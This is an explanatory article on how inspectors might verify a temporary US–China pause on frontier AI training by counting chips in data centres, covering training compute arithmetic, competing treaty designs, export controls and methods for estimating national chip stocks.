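# Verifying a temporary US–China AI compute pause by inspecting data centres and counting chips

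## What a temporary compute pause is and why inspectors would count chips

A compute pause is a temporary agreement to stop the computing used to train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, or to hold it at an agreed level. The pause considered here would bind the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Its supporters mostly want time. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the means of controlling AI are falling behind its abilities, and that catching up requires time more than semiconductors, energy or capital. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. If the two governments signed one, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and the most direct way to get it would be to send inspectors into data centres to count the chips.

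### What training is and what it runs on

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures how far the model's predictions are from the real text, works out how much each number contributed to the error, and adjusts all the numbers slightly. It repeats this with new batches, covering trillions of words in total. In a second stage, post-training, developers improve the model on chosen tasks such as programming. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, with the numbers fixed.

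Engineers give the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × (numbers in the model) × (pieces of text processed)

where a "piece" is a word or part of a word. A model of one trillion numbers, trained on about 17 trillion pieces of text, comes to roughly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

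That is far too much for any single machine. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. It spends much of its time waiting for data, so a reasonable estimate of its actual speed is 40% of that peak. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take one H100 about 8,000 years, or about 29,000 of them working together 100 days.

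Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. A chip twice as fast counts as two. Nvidia's H200 counts as one because its arithmetic speed matches the H100's, even though its larger memory makes it noticeably faster at some jobs. The unit is therefore rough, but it is much better than having no common measure for a stock that mixes Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei Ascends.

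An inspector entering a data centre would find these chips grouped into servers, racks and halls. Each chip, on its module, is about the size of a hand and draws up to 700 watts. Eight H100s typically sit in one server, a metal box about 35 centimetres high that also holds ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and draws around 10 kilowatts. Racks, which are cabinets about two metres tall, hold the servers. Four such servers make a rack of 32 chips, but some newer designs fit 72 chips into one rack and cool them with liquid because air cannot remove that much heat. Rows of racks fill a hall, and a large site has several halls.

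At 32 to a rack, the 29,000 chips in the example would fill about 900 racks. Including cooling, they would draw over 40 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 30,000 American homes. They would also need dense, fast cabling, because chips training one model together must continually exchange results. A frontier training site therefore typically has a great many closely linked chips in a building with an industrial power supply and a cooling system.

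### Why count chips

Frontier training also needs code, data and skilled people, and a pause could in principle restrict any of these, but all three are hard to inspect. The code for a training run fits on a pocket drive and can be copied in seconds, so an inspector who found and sealed one copy would learn nothing about any others. Training data takes up more space but can be copied just as exactly. Researchers can't be copied, so inspectors could count them, but a count wouldn't show what they know or what they are working on, which is what matters for a pause.

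Chips, by contrast, can be duplicated only in a highly specialised factory. Each is expensive, occupies one place, and does nothing without electricity. Few companies design chips and fewer still can manufacture them, so production and sales leave records. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, bases its case for checking a slowdown partly on this concentration of suppliers. Under its proposal, auditors could compare the main suppliers' production and sales records with the computing power in declared projects, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further precaution.

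What a count gives is a ceiling. The most training a party can do during a pause is

(number of chips) × (speed of each) × (share of that speed achieved) × (length of the pause)

and an inspector can establish the first two terms by looking. The ceiling applies to arithmetic, though, and better training methods get a more capable model out of the same arithmetic. Nor does a count show how much of the permitted capacity went into training, because the chips that train models also run them. A hall of H100s answering customers' questions today could be training a model next week.

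### The three things inspectors must show

Verification would start from a baseline declaration, each party's opening statement of how many AI chips it holds, of what types and where. The places on that list are declared sites. Inspectors then have to establish that:

1. the declared chips are all there;
2. those chips are not doing forbidden training;
3. no significant stock of chips lies anywhere else.

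Checking that the declared chips are present is laborious but finite. Inspectors know the address and the number of chips declared there, and they can compare the declared list with what is in the racks. The count also has to stay valid between visits, because chips break, move and get replaced, but inspectors always know which chips they are looking for.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder than counting them, because an inspector standing beside a rack cannot see what it is computing, and the host also runs legitimately secret work on the same machines. But inspectors know where the machines are, so they can ask for logs, measure power, look at the cabling, or have the host switch the equipment off.

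Undeclared chips are harder to check for, because inspectors must show that there are none anywhere in the country. A search may find nothing either because no chips are hidden or because they are hidden well. Inspectors cannot enter every warehouse, factory and military base, so they also need an independent estimate of the country's total number of chips. Subtracting the chips they have counted from that estimate gives the number unaccounted for.

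The error in the estimate of a country's chips can be large enough to hide a violation. In a hypothetical case, trade and production records suggest that a country has acquired one million H100-equivalents, give or take 10%, and inspectors count 950,000 at declared sites. The gap of 50,000 is well within the margin of error. It could come from scrapped chips and bad bookkeeping, or from a hidden data centre, where 50,000 H100s could finish the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run described above in about two months.

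So inspectors can try to show that any hidden stock of chips must be small, but they cannot promise that there is none. The detection floor is the smallest hidden stock that the whole system of counts, records, satellites and visits can be expected to find. The pause is verifiable, in any useful sense, if a stock below that floor could not do much forbidden training before the pause ends.

AI Frontiers argues that an audit of the major suppliers would let both governments measure the number of chips in existence. This is most plausible for chips from a few well-documented Western supply chains, and it gets harder as China makes more of its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they may buy under licence, while China tries to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed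 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An audit would therefore have to cover Chinese factories. It would also have to cover third countries. The same report describes new US restrictions on overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, and a count confined to China would miss every chip in them.

### Where the talks stand

The current push for a slowdown came from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). The signatories asked for the means to slow development, which is a more modest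 request than a pause. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and leaders of several other AI companies called outright for slower development.

Neither government took this up. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Safety* that President Donald Trump said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the concerns. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering".

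The governments did discuss an incident alert system. On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and that the American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks.

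Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. When it ended, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same two items. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. An incident channel carries only what a government chooses to share, and it gives nobody the right to inspect a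 building.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue should include an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that a human must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) starts from that earlier agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets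 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer than Bessent's. It reports Xi's calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention a military agreement.

At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips and export controls also remained unresolved. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government's announcements from these meetings include a pause, a limit on computing or a right of inspection.

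### Could the two governments agree to one?

Optimists hold that the technology is good enough and the obstacle is political. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that people can do the inspecting now, if each country gives the other's inspectors access to staff, logs and hardware at its leading AI companies. Many sceptics assume that inspection must wait for devices that can check what a chip is doing without exposing its owner's secrets, and that can withstand a hostile state. Such devices may be years away. Inspectors could learn trade secrets, but the commentary argues that states can already steal these easily, so openness would give away less than it seems. That may be right about commercial secrets, but it is less persuasive about military ones, and inspectors looking for hidden chips would eventually ask to see military sites. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International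 Peace, is more cautious about the methods. He calls the science of verification "nascent" and says its technical limits are still unclear.

Others think distrust rules a deal out. Kevin Allison, one of the Center for European Policy Analysis fellows whom Lewis and colleagues gathered before the September summit, saw no realistic path to an AI agreement, because the two sides mean different things by "risk" and Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Party. Allison's best case was a working group, a hotline or a framework for further talks, which is close to what the summit delivered. Elly Rostoum recalled that an earlier US–China deal to stop hacking each other is "pretty much gone now". The US–Soviet precedent is also less reassuring in Beijing than in Washington. AI Frontiers cites American and Russian inspectors counting each other's warheads as proof that rivals can do this. But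 Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) reports that a counterpart in Beijing replied "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" when its columnist raised US–Soviet nuclear coordination.

The pessimists' forecasts have been more accurate so far, but they were about a summit held in ordinary conditions. The optimists' argument, which nobody can test in advance, is about what would happen after a shock, such as an AI-caused disaster that frightens both governments. Emily Otto, another of the fellows, thinks the fear of losing control of AI is common ground, and Singer thinks China's position could shift if its own companies' models began to show signs of catastrophic risk.

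A third group would change China's incentives without waiting for a scare. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Beijing might see a freeze at present levels as such a deal, since it would preserve the American lead for as long as it lasted. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's progress, to get a pause that binds both countries. Chip exports are an obvious source of leverage, and one reason to take the idea seriously is that, according to Stanciuc, Beijing has pressed to reopen the export controls more consistently than it has pressed for anything else. That leverage will shrink as China learns to make more of its own chips, but Bessent thinks the Chinese industry is "probably many years behind". If he is right,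 the threat will remain useful for some time.

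## Writing a pause that inspectors can check

The two governments have to write down what a pause forbids before anyone can inspect it, and some wordings are much easier to check than others. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites that choice in its draft treaty on AI. Negotiators of a compute pause would face a similar trade-off. A ban on "dangerous AI research" might come closest to what they want, but inspectors would have nothing to count.

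### Five forms of pause

Published proposals describe at least five forms of pause. All of them require some search for undeclared chips, but they differ a good deal in what inspectors must verify at declared sites.

| Form of pause | What inspectors count | What inspectors watch | Cost to the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off large clusters | Clusters above an agreed size, and their chips | Power supply and seals | Very high while it lasts, because AI services stop too |
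| Freeze the number of installed chips | All installed chips, with their speeds | Deliveries, replacements and factory output | Low at first, rising as demand grows |
| Allow inference but no training | All chips at declared sites | What the chips are computing | Moderate: existing services continue, new models stop |
| Cap the FLOP of any training run | Chips, and the operations each run uses | The start, length and purpose of runs | Low or moderate, depending on the cap |
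| Destroy an agreed share of chips | The whole national stock, then the destroyed chips | The destruction itself, and later production | High and irreversible |

Switching clusters off is the easiest form of pause to check. A large hall draws tens of megawatts when it is working and almost nothing when its power is cut. An inspector can confirm the shutdown with a power meter and some seals, and learns very little about the owner's business. This may also be the only form of pause that inspectors could verify now. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a training pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the tools for checking what chips are doing aren't ready.

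A freeze on installed chips would let existing services continue, but it would also let training continue. A country with one million H100s could still complete more than 30 runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP every 100 days. The freeze would also have to be measured in H100-equivalents, or a party could replace old chips with faster ones without exceeding the limit. A freeze therefore works better as a supplement to another rule than as a pause on its own.

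Allowing only inference would stop training while keeping AI services running. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could require AI companies to use all their computing for inference for outside customers. The limit to outside customers would keep companies from running their models internally to do AI research. The think tank IFP describes a looser arrangement, in which computing would move from the riskiest kinds of automated AI research to inference and new applications once that research crossed a danger threshold. Under this arrangement, inspectors would have to judge what a computation was for, which is even harder than telling training from inference.

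A FLOP cap allows small training runs and forbids large ones. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) favour computing as the trigger because it is quantifiable and because a regulator can apply it before a model exists. Tests of a finished model come later and can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. The weakness of a cap is that inspectors have to decide what counts as one run. A developer could train up to the cap, stop, and start a "new" run from the half-finished model. The treaty would therefore have to apply the cap to all the computing that went into a model, including the computing used to train any earlier model it was built on.

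### Destroying chips

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and co-author of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes a US–China deal that he thinks is easy to verify and is overlooked by people who call such deals unverifiable. Each country would destroy a fraction of its chips when AI reaches an agreed level of capability. Checking that a chip has been crushed is much easier than checking that it isn't being used to advance AI. Greenblatt concedes that a well-run comprehensive deal would be better, since it would keep the chips for safety research and ordinary business. The proposal assumes that each government has a good idea of how many chips the other has. Greenblatt expects intelligence agencies to estimate the total to within 5%, partly because neither country is likely to start hiding chips until late, so normal records will exist.

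One reply was that such accuracy is possible but hard to be confident about. Public estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differ by 50%, and China might reasonably distrust American chipmakers' production records. The reply added that the error matters more as the share destroyed rises.

Suppose a country has one million chips, of which 50,000 (5%) were never counted. It declares 950,000 and destroys 90% of them, or 855,000. That leaves 95,000 declared chips and 50,000 uncounted ones, 145,000 in all, when the treaty was meant to leave 100,000. The reply rounded this to half as much again as intended. More generally, if *d* is the share destroyed and *u* the share never counted,

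surviving chips ÷ intended survivors = 1 + *u* × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

With 5% of chips uncounted, destroying half the stock leaves only 5% more chips than intended, but destroying 99% leaves nearly six times as many as intended. Another problem is that, in the example, no inspector has ever seen about a third of the remaining chips. Destruction makes the declared sites very simple to deal with, but it also makes failing to find an undeclared site much more serious.

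Others compared the proposal with the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals. A critic replied that surplus warheads contribute nothing to an economy, while even old GPUs can do useful civilian work. That is a strong reason not to destroy chips in a temporary pause, since the loss would outlast the agreement.

The better argument for destroying chips is that idle ones can start training again within hours or days if the agreement collapses. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both the chips and the factories were gone, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They still prefer to keep the chips and monitor them, because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use. A government that doubted this would have more reason to favour destruction.

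### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. Their draft of November 2025 combines a FLOP cap with a requirement to gather chips into declared sites. They have in mind a halt that might last decades, so some of its limits are stricter than a temporary pause would need. Its thresholds are:

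- above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, training is illegal;
- from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, training needs prior approval and monitoring;
- below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, training is free of both;
- further training of an existing model is illegal above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

They would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The main cap is a little below the roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, which leaves some margin for better training methods. The lower cap on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and had published many of them for anyone to download. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could stop large modifications to them.

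A developer planning a run in the monitored band would submit its code, training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be physically present and approve the run in writing, so each country could veto the other's medium-sized training runs. Both might find this veto harder to accept than the cap. The draft would allow for exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

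The rule on chips applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or have connections between their servers faster than 25 gigabits a second, a speed above that of internet connections outside data centres. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are therefore not covered, but adding a third brings all three under the treaty. A group can exceed the memory limit before it exceeds the computing limit. Ten H200s have more memory than the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s, so they would be a covered cluster even though they count as only ten H100-equivalents of computing power.

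Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of chip types, quantities, locations, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was being used for, its operator would have to switch it off.

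### Is 16 chips too low?

The limit of 16 follows from the FLOP thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its peak speed in an 8-bit number format, which is about twice as fast as the more usual 16-bit format. At that speed, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. An unmonitored group could easily do the training that needs no approval, but the illegal kind would take two years or more.

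A reader of the draft objected that this was needlessly strict. The reader estimated that the largest training runs so far had used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and calculated that 16 H100s, at half their 16-bit speed, would take 1,981 years to match one. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader proposed a limit of about 64 H100s. Even with training methods ten times as efficient, 64 would need about 50 years to match one of those runs.

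Using the draft's faster assumptions for every case gives:

| Unmonitored chips | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 64 H100s | 1.8 days | 6 months | 250 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 hours | 12 days | 16 years |

The two sides mostly disagree about which training to prevent. A limit of 16 chips is far lower than necessary if the aim is to stop anyone from matching the present frontier. But to stop runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit must be under 64 chips, because 64 are enough to complete such a run in six months.

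The length of the pause matters as well, and here the objection is stronger than it first appears. On these assumptions 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is 32 H100-years of work, so the largest group that cannot finish such a run during the pause is

32 H100s ÷ (length of the pause in years)

That gives a limit of 16 for a two-year pause, 32 for one year and 64 for six months. With a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, these limits would be a hundred times larger, so groups of up to 6,400 could go unmonitored during a six-month pause. A limit of 16 makes sense for a long pause with a low cap, but in a short pause aimed at frontier training, inspectors would have to track down equipment that could not do much harm in the time available.

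Small data centres would also be difficult to find. Scher and colleagues think those with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They acknowledge that their own limit will probably be hard to enforce. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan in *AI 2040*, about 99% of the computing relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. That supports a higher limit, but the remaining 1% could still be dangerous. If a country had ten million H100-equivalents, 1% would be 100,000, and developers might link many small groups of chips over ordinary internet connections to train one model. A treaty with a higher limit would still need a rule against such linking, and that rule would be hard to enforce.

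### Which chips count

No sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Gaming graphics cards can train small models, and a list of named products would be out of date as soon as a manufacturer released a new one. The MIRI draft avoids much of this problem by adding up the performance of a group of chips. If the group could be set up for AI and its total exceeds the limit, it counts, whatever the manufacturer calls the chips.

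The measure it uses, total processing performance (TPP), comes from American export controls. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the score hardly changes. A manufacturer therefore can't lower a chip's score just by quoting its speed for a different number format.

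The pause also needs a rule for uninstalled chips, because a freeze on installed chips alone would let a country stockpile chips during the pause and install them all on the day it ended. Under the MIRI draft, new chips are monitored from the factory until they are in a declared facility, and factories that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips. Any transfer needs 14 days' notice and approval. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so a country can't write off chips on paper and keep them.

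Chips on order are harder to deal with in a temporary pause. Cancelling deliveries would hurt the chipmakers, while putting the new chips in sealed storage would keep the count accurate but favour whichever country had more on order. If the treaty counted only chips delivered after it took effect, both countries would rush to take delivery beforehand, so negotiators might prefer a cut-off date before the talks became public.

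Exempting military and intelligence sites would make the treaty easier to sign, but it would also let each country legally put chips where no inspector could visit. Scher and colleagues include these sites, but allow sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. They admit that unequal treatment could weaken support for the agreement.

Another option is to exempt a quota of chips, but the quota would probably have to be small. On the draft's assumptions, 10,000 exempt H100s could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about four months, while 1,000 would need more than three years. A quota of 1,000 might be tolerable in a one-year pause with a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but it would not protect a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

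### Chips in other countries

A treaty that covered only chips on US and Chinese soil would give both countries a reason to train AI models elsewhere. For example, a Malaysian company could buy Nvidia chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese AI developer. Neither the chips' location nor their ownership would show that they were training Chinese models. American companies also have data centres abroad, and China would want those counted.

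American export controls have moved towards counting by user. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026).

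Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one system, and it applies to chips already abroad if their owner later switches to serving Chinese customers. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

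A pause could borrow the rule for linked sites and the idea of checking the customer's parent company. The threshold is less suitable, because on the MIRI draft's assumptions, 758 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 15 days, although 10<sup>26</sup> would take them more than four years. A Chinese company could also rent just under the threshold at several unconnected data centres. An export licence does not give Chinese inspectors, or anyone else, the right to enter a building in Malaysia.

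The amounts involved are probably too large to ignore. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares the computing installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In its scenario for 2027, it estimates that strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, together with an end to H200 export licences, would widen the American lead from sixfold to twelvefold. If the American stock is the same in both cases, about half the computing available to Chinese firms depends on those three channels.

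The practical solution is to count each chip once, where it is located, and record its owner and users. This requires the host country's consent. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese pressure to bring nearly all other countries into the agreement, and would deny AI chips to most of those that stayed out. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special case because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is also outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but accepts international nuclear inspectors through a three-way agreement with the United States and the inspectors' agency. A similar agreement could cover its chip factories.

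### How long the pause lasts

Crude rules have large advantages for a pause of a few months. The MIRI draft's 120 days for registering and moving chips would take up two-thirds of a six-month pause. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative in which countries would deal with data centres of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. In a short pause, countries could switch off those sites and leave most of the smaller ones alone. Lifland and colleagues treat a complete stop to frontier improvement as a stopgap. They think the US government could impose one on American companies with essentially no further preparation.

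A shutdown becomes much harder to sustain over several years. AI chips typically have a working life of only a few years, so a two-year shutdown would waste much of their value, and companies and customers would have more reason each month to demand its end. Governments would need a way to let inference resume, which means checking what the chips are doing. Hardware that can do this securely even when a state is secretly tampering with it could take two to five years to develop, according to a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues. Scher and colleagues still consider that estimate the most relevant, and they hope that adding such devices to chips already under inspection would take one or two years.

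A fixed FLOP cap also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 1.7 in six months and 243 in five years. A cap set with a cautious margin can allow for the six-month change but not the five-year one. A pause would probably slow the trend, because researchers need computing for experiments too, but nobody knows by how much. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should revise the cap regularly, and lower it when a model matches earlier performance with less computing. The MIRI draft goes further and bans research into more efficient training. Inspectors would then have to monitor people as well as chips, which is a lot to require for a six-month pause but may be unavoidable for a ten-year one.

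Longer agreements may limit training rather than pause it. After their stopgap, Lifland and colleagues would let training resume under quotas, with perhaps 70% of a company's computing reserved for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Auditors would check that the company had published the research's code and results, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to decide whether it was really about safety. Publication also removes much of the advantage of using that 25% to get ahead. But the remaining 5% could still be a lot of computing, such as 50,000 H100-equivalents for a company with a million.

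AI Futures Project imagines a US–China agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040 while companies in several countries advance slowly and publish their research. That plan needs verification equipment that a short shutdown could do without. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that this equipment would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars. A million idle H100s would tie up about $31 billion, at the roughly $31,000 per chip implied by the MIRI draft's 2025 prices. For a pause lasting years, the equipment could therefore be cheaper than leaving the chips idle.

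## Estimating how many AI chips each country holds

A baseline declaration is of little use unless the other party has its own idea of what the total should be. The calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − failed and scrapped chips

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows the calculation on a small scale. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 might have been in storage, in transit or in China, and the two totals are not enough to determine which. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. According to Rhodium Group,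 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, on 23 November 2026.

The opening stock is the easiest term to estimate for a whole country. Sales have grown so fast that an estimate can start in 2022 and ignore almost all older chips. Epoch AI estimates that the main chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, more than half of them in that year.

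### Production and sales records

In a finished AI chip, logic dies do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold the data, and a base layer of silicon connects them. A Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the H100 generation, has two logic dies and eight stacks of memory. A million Blackwells require two million working dies and eight million stacks, and the companies that supply these parts keep their own records. For each quarter of 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI estimates how much HBM the leading chip designers used, along with how much they used of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's advanced wafers and advanced packaging. Its *AI chip components documentation* recommends comparing those amounts with estimates of total supply to check the sales figures.

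Estimating chip production from the supply of one input only works well if that input is the scarcest. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, calculates that 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would yield millions of dies a month for Huawei's Ascend chips. The firm conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at more than twice that many wafers. Huawei makes far fewer chips than this capacity would allow because it can't get enough memory, so an estimate based on wafers would be much too high.

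Chip designers' financial accounts give a more direct estimate. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the revenue from AI computing hardware, divides it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price per chip. The result depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI's method gives about $126 billion of revenue from the H100 and H200 up to October 2025, which would mean about five million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000.

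Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a way to check the model in late 2025 by disclosing total shipments outside China. The results were:

| Chips shipped to October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million |
| All, in H100-equivalents (Blackwell = 2.5) | 10.7 million | 11.5 million |

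The model underestimated the number of chips by only 2%, because its errors partly cancelled out, but it underestimated computing power by about 7%. Huang actually said six million Blackwells, counting each chip's two dies as separate GPUs. A declaration would have to define what counts as one chip, or two honest parties could disagree by a factor of two.

Estimates are less reliable for chips that a company designs for its own data centres. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom and does not publish the number, so Epoch AI estimates their price from the cost of their parts plus Broadcom's likely profit. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, using satellite images of data centres, company statements and analysts' reports. Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The error of 1.1 million chips was equivalent to about 730,000 H100s, counting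 one and a half Trainium2s as one H100.

Some Chinese records are surprisingly detailed. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, reported making 127,673 units and selling 117,436 in 2025. Excluding small chips for other devices, Epoch AI concludes that Cambricon sold about 110,000 AI chips, worth roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents. The gap between production and sales also matters for a treaty, because it suggests that around 10,000 units went into storage.

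### Following the chips after the sale

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a server assembler. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the assembled servers reach their final customer later and can take further weeks or months to install. If the world buys 25 million H100-equivalents a year, two months of deliveries amount to about four million. Both countries would therefore have to declare their stocks as of the same day and include chips at assemblers and in warehouses. They would also have to include unsold chips, which Epoch AI's main figures leave out.

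Cloud companies' accounts help show who bought the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among them partly by their capital spending. But inspectors also need to know where the chips are, which ownership doesn't establish. An American company may have chips in Ireland or Malaysia, and a joint venture may own the chips in a building under another company's name.

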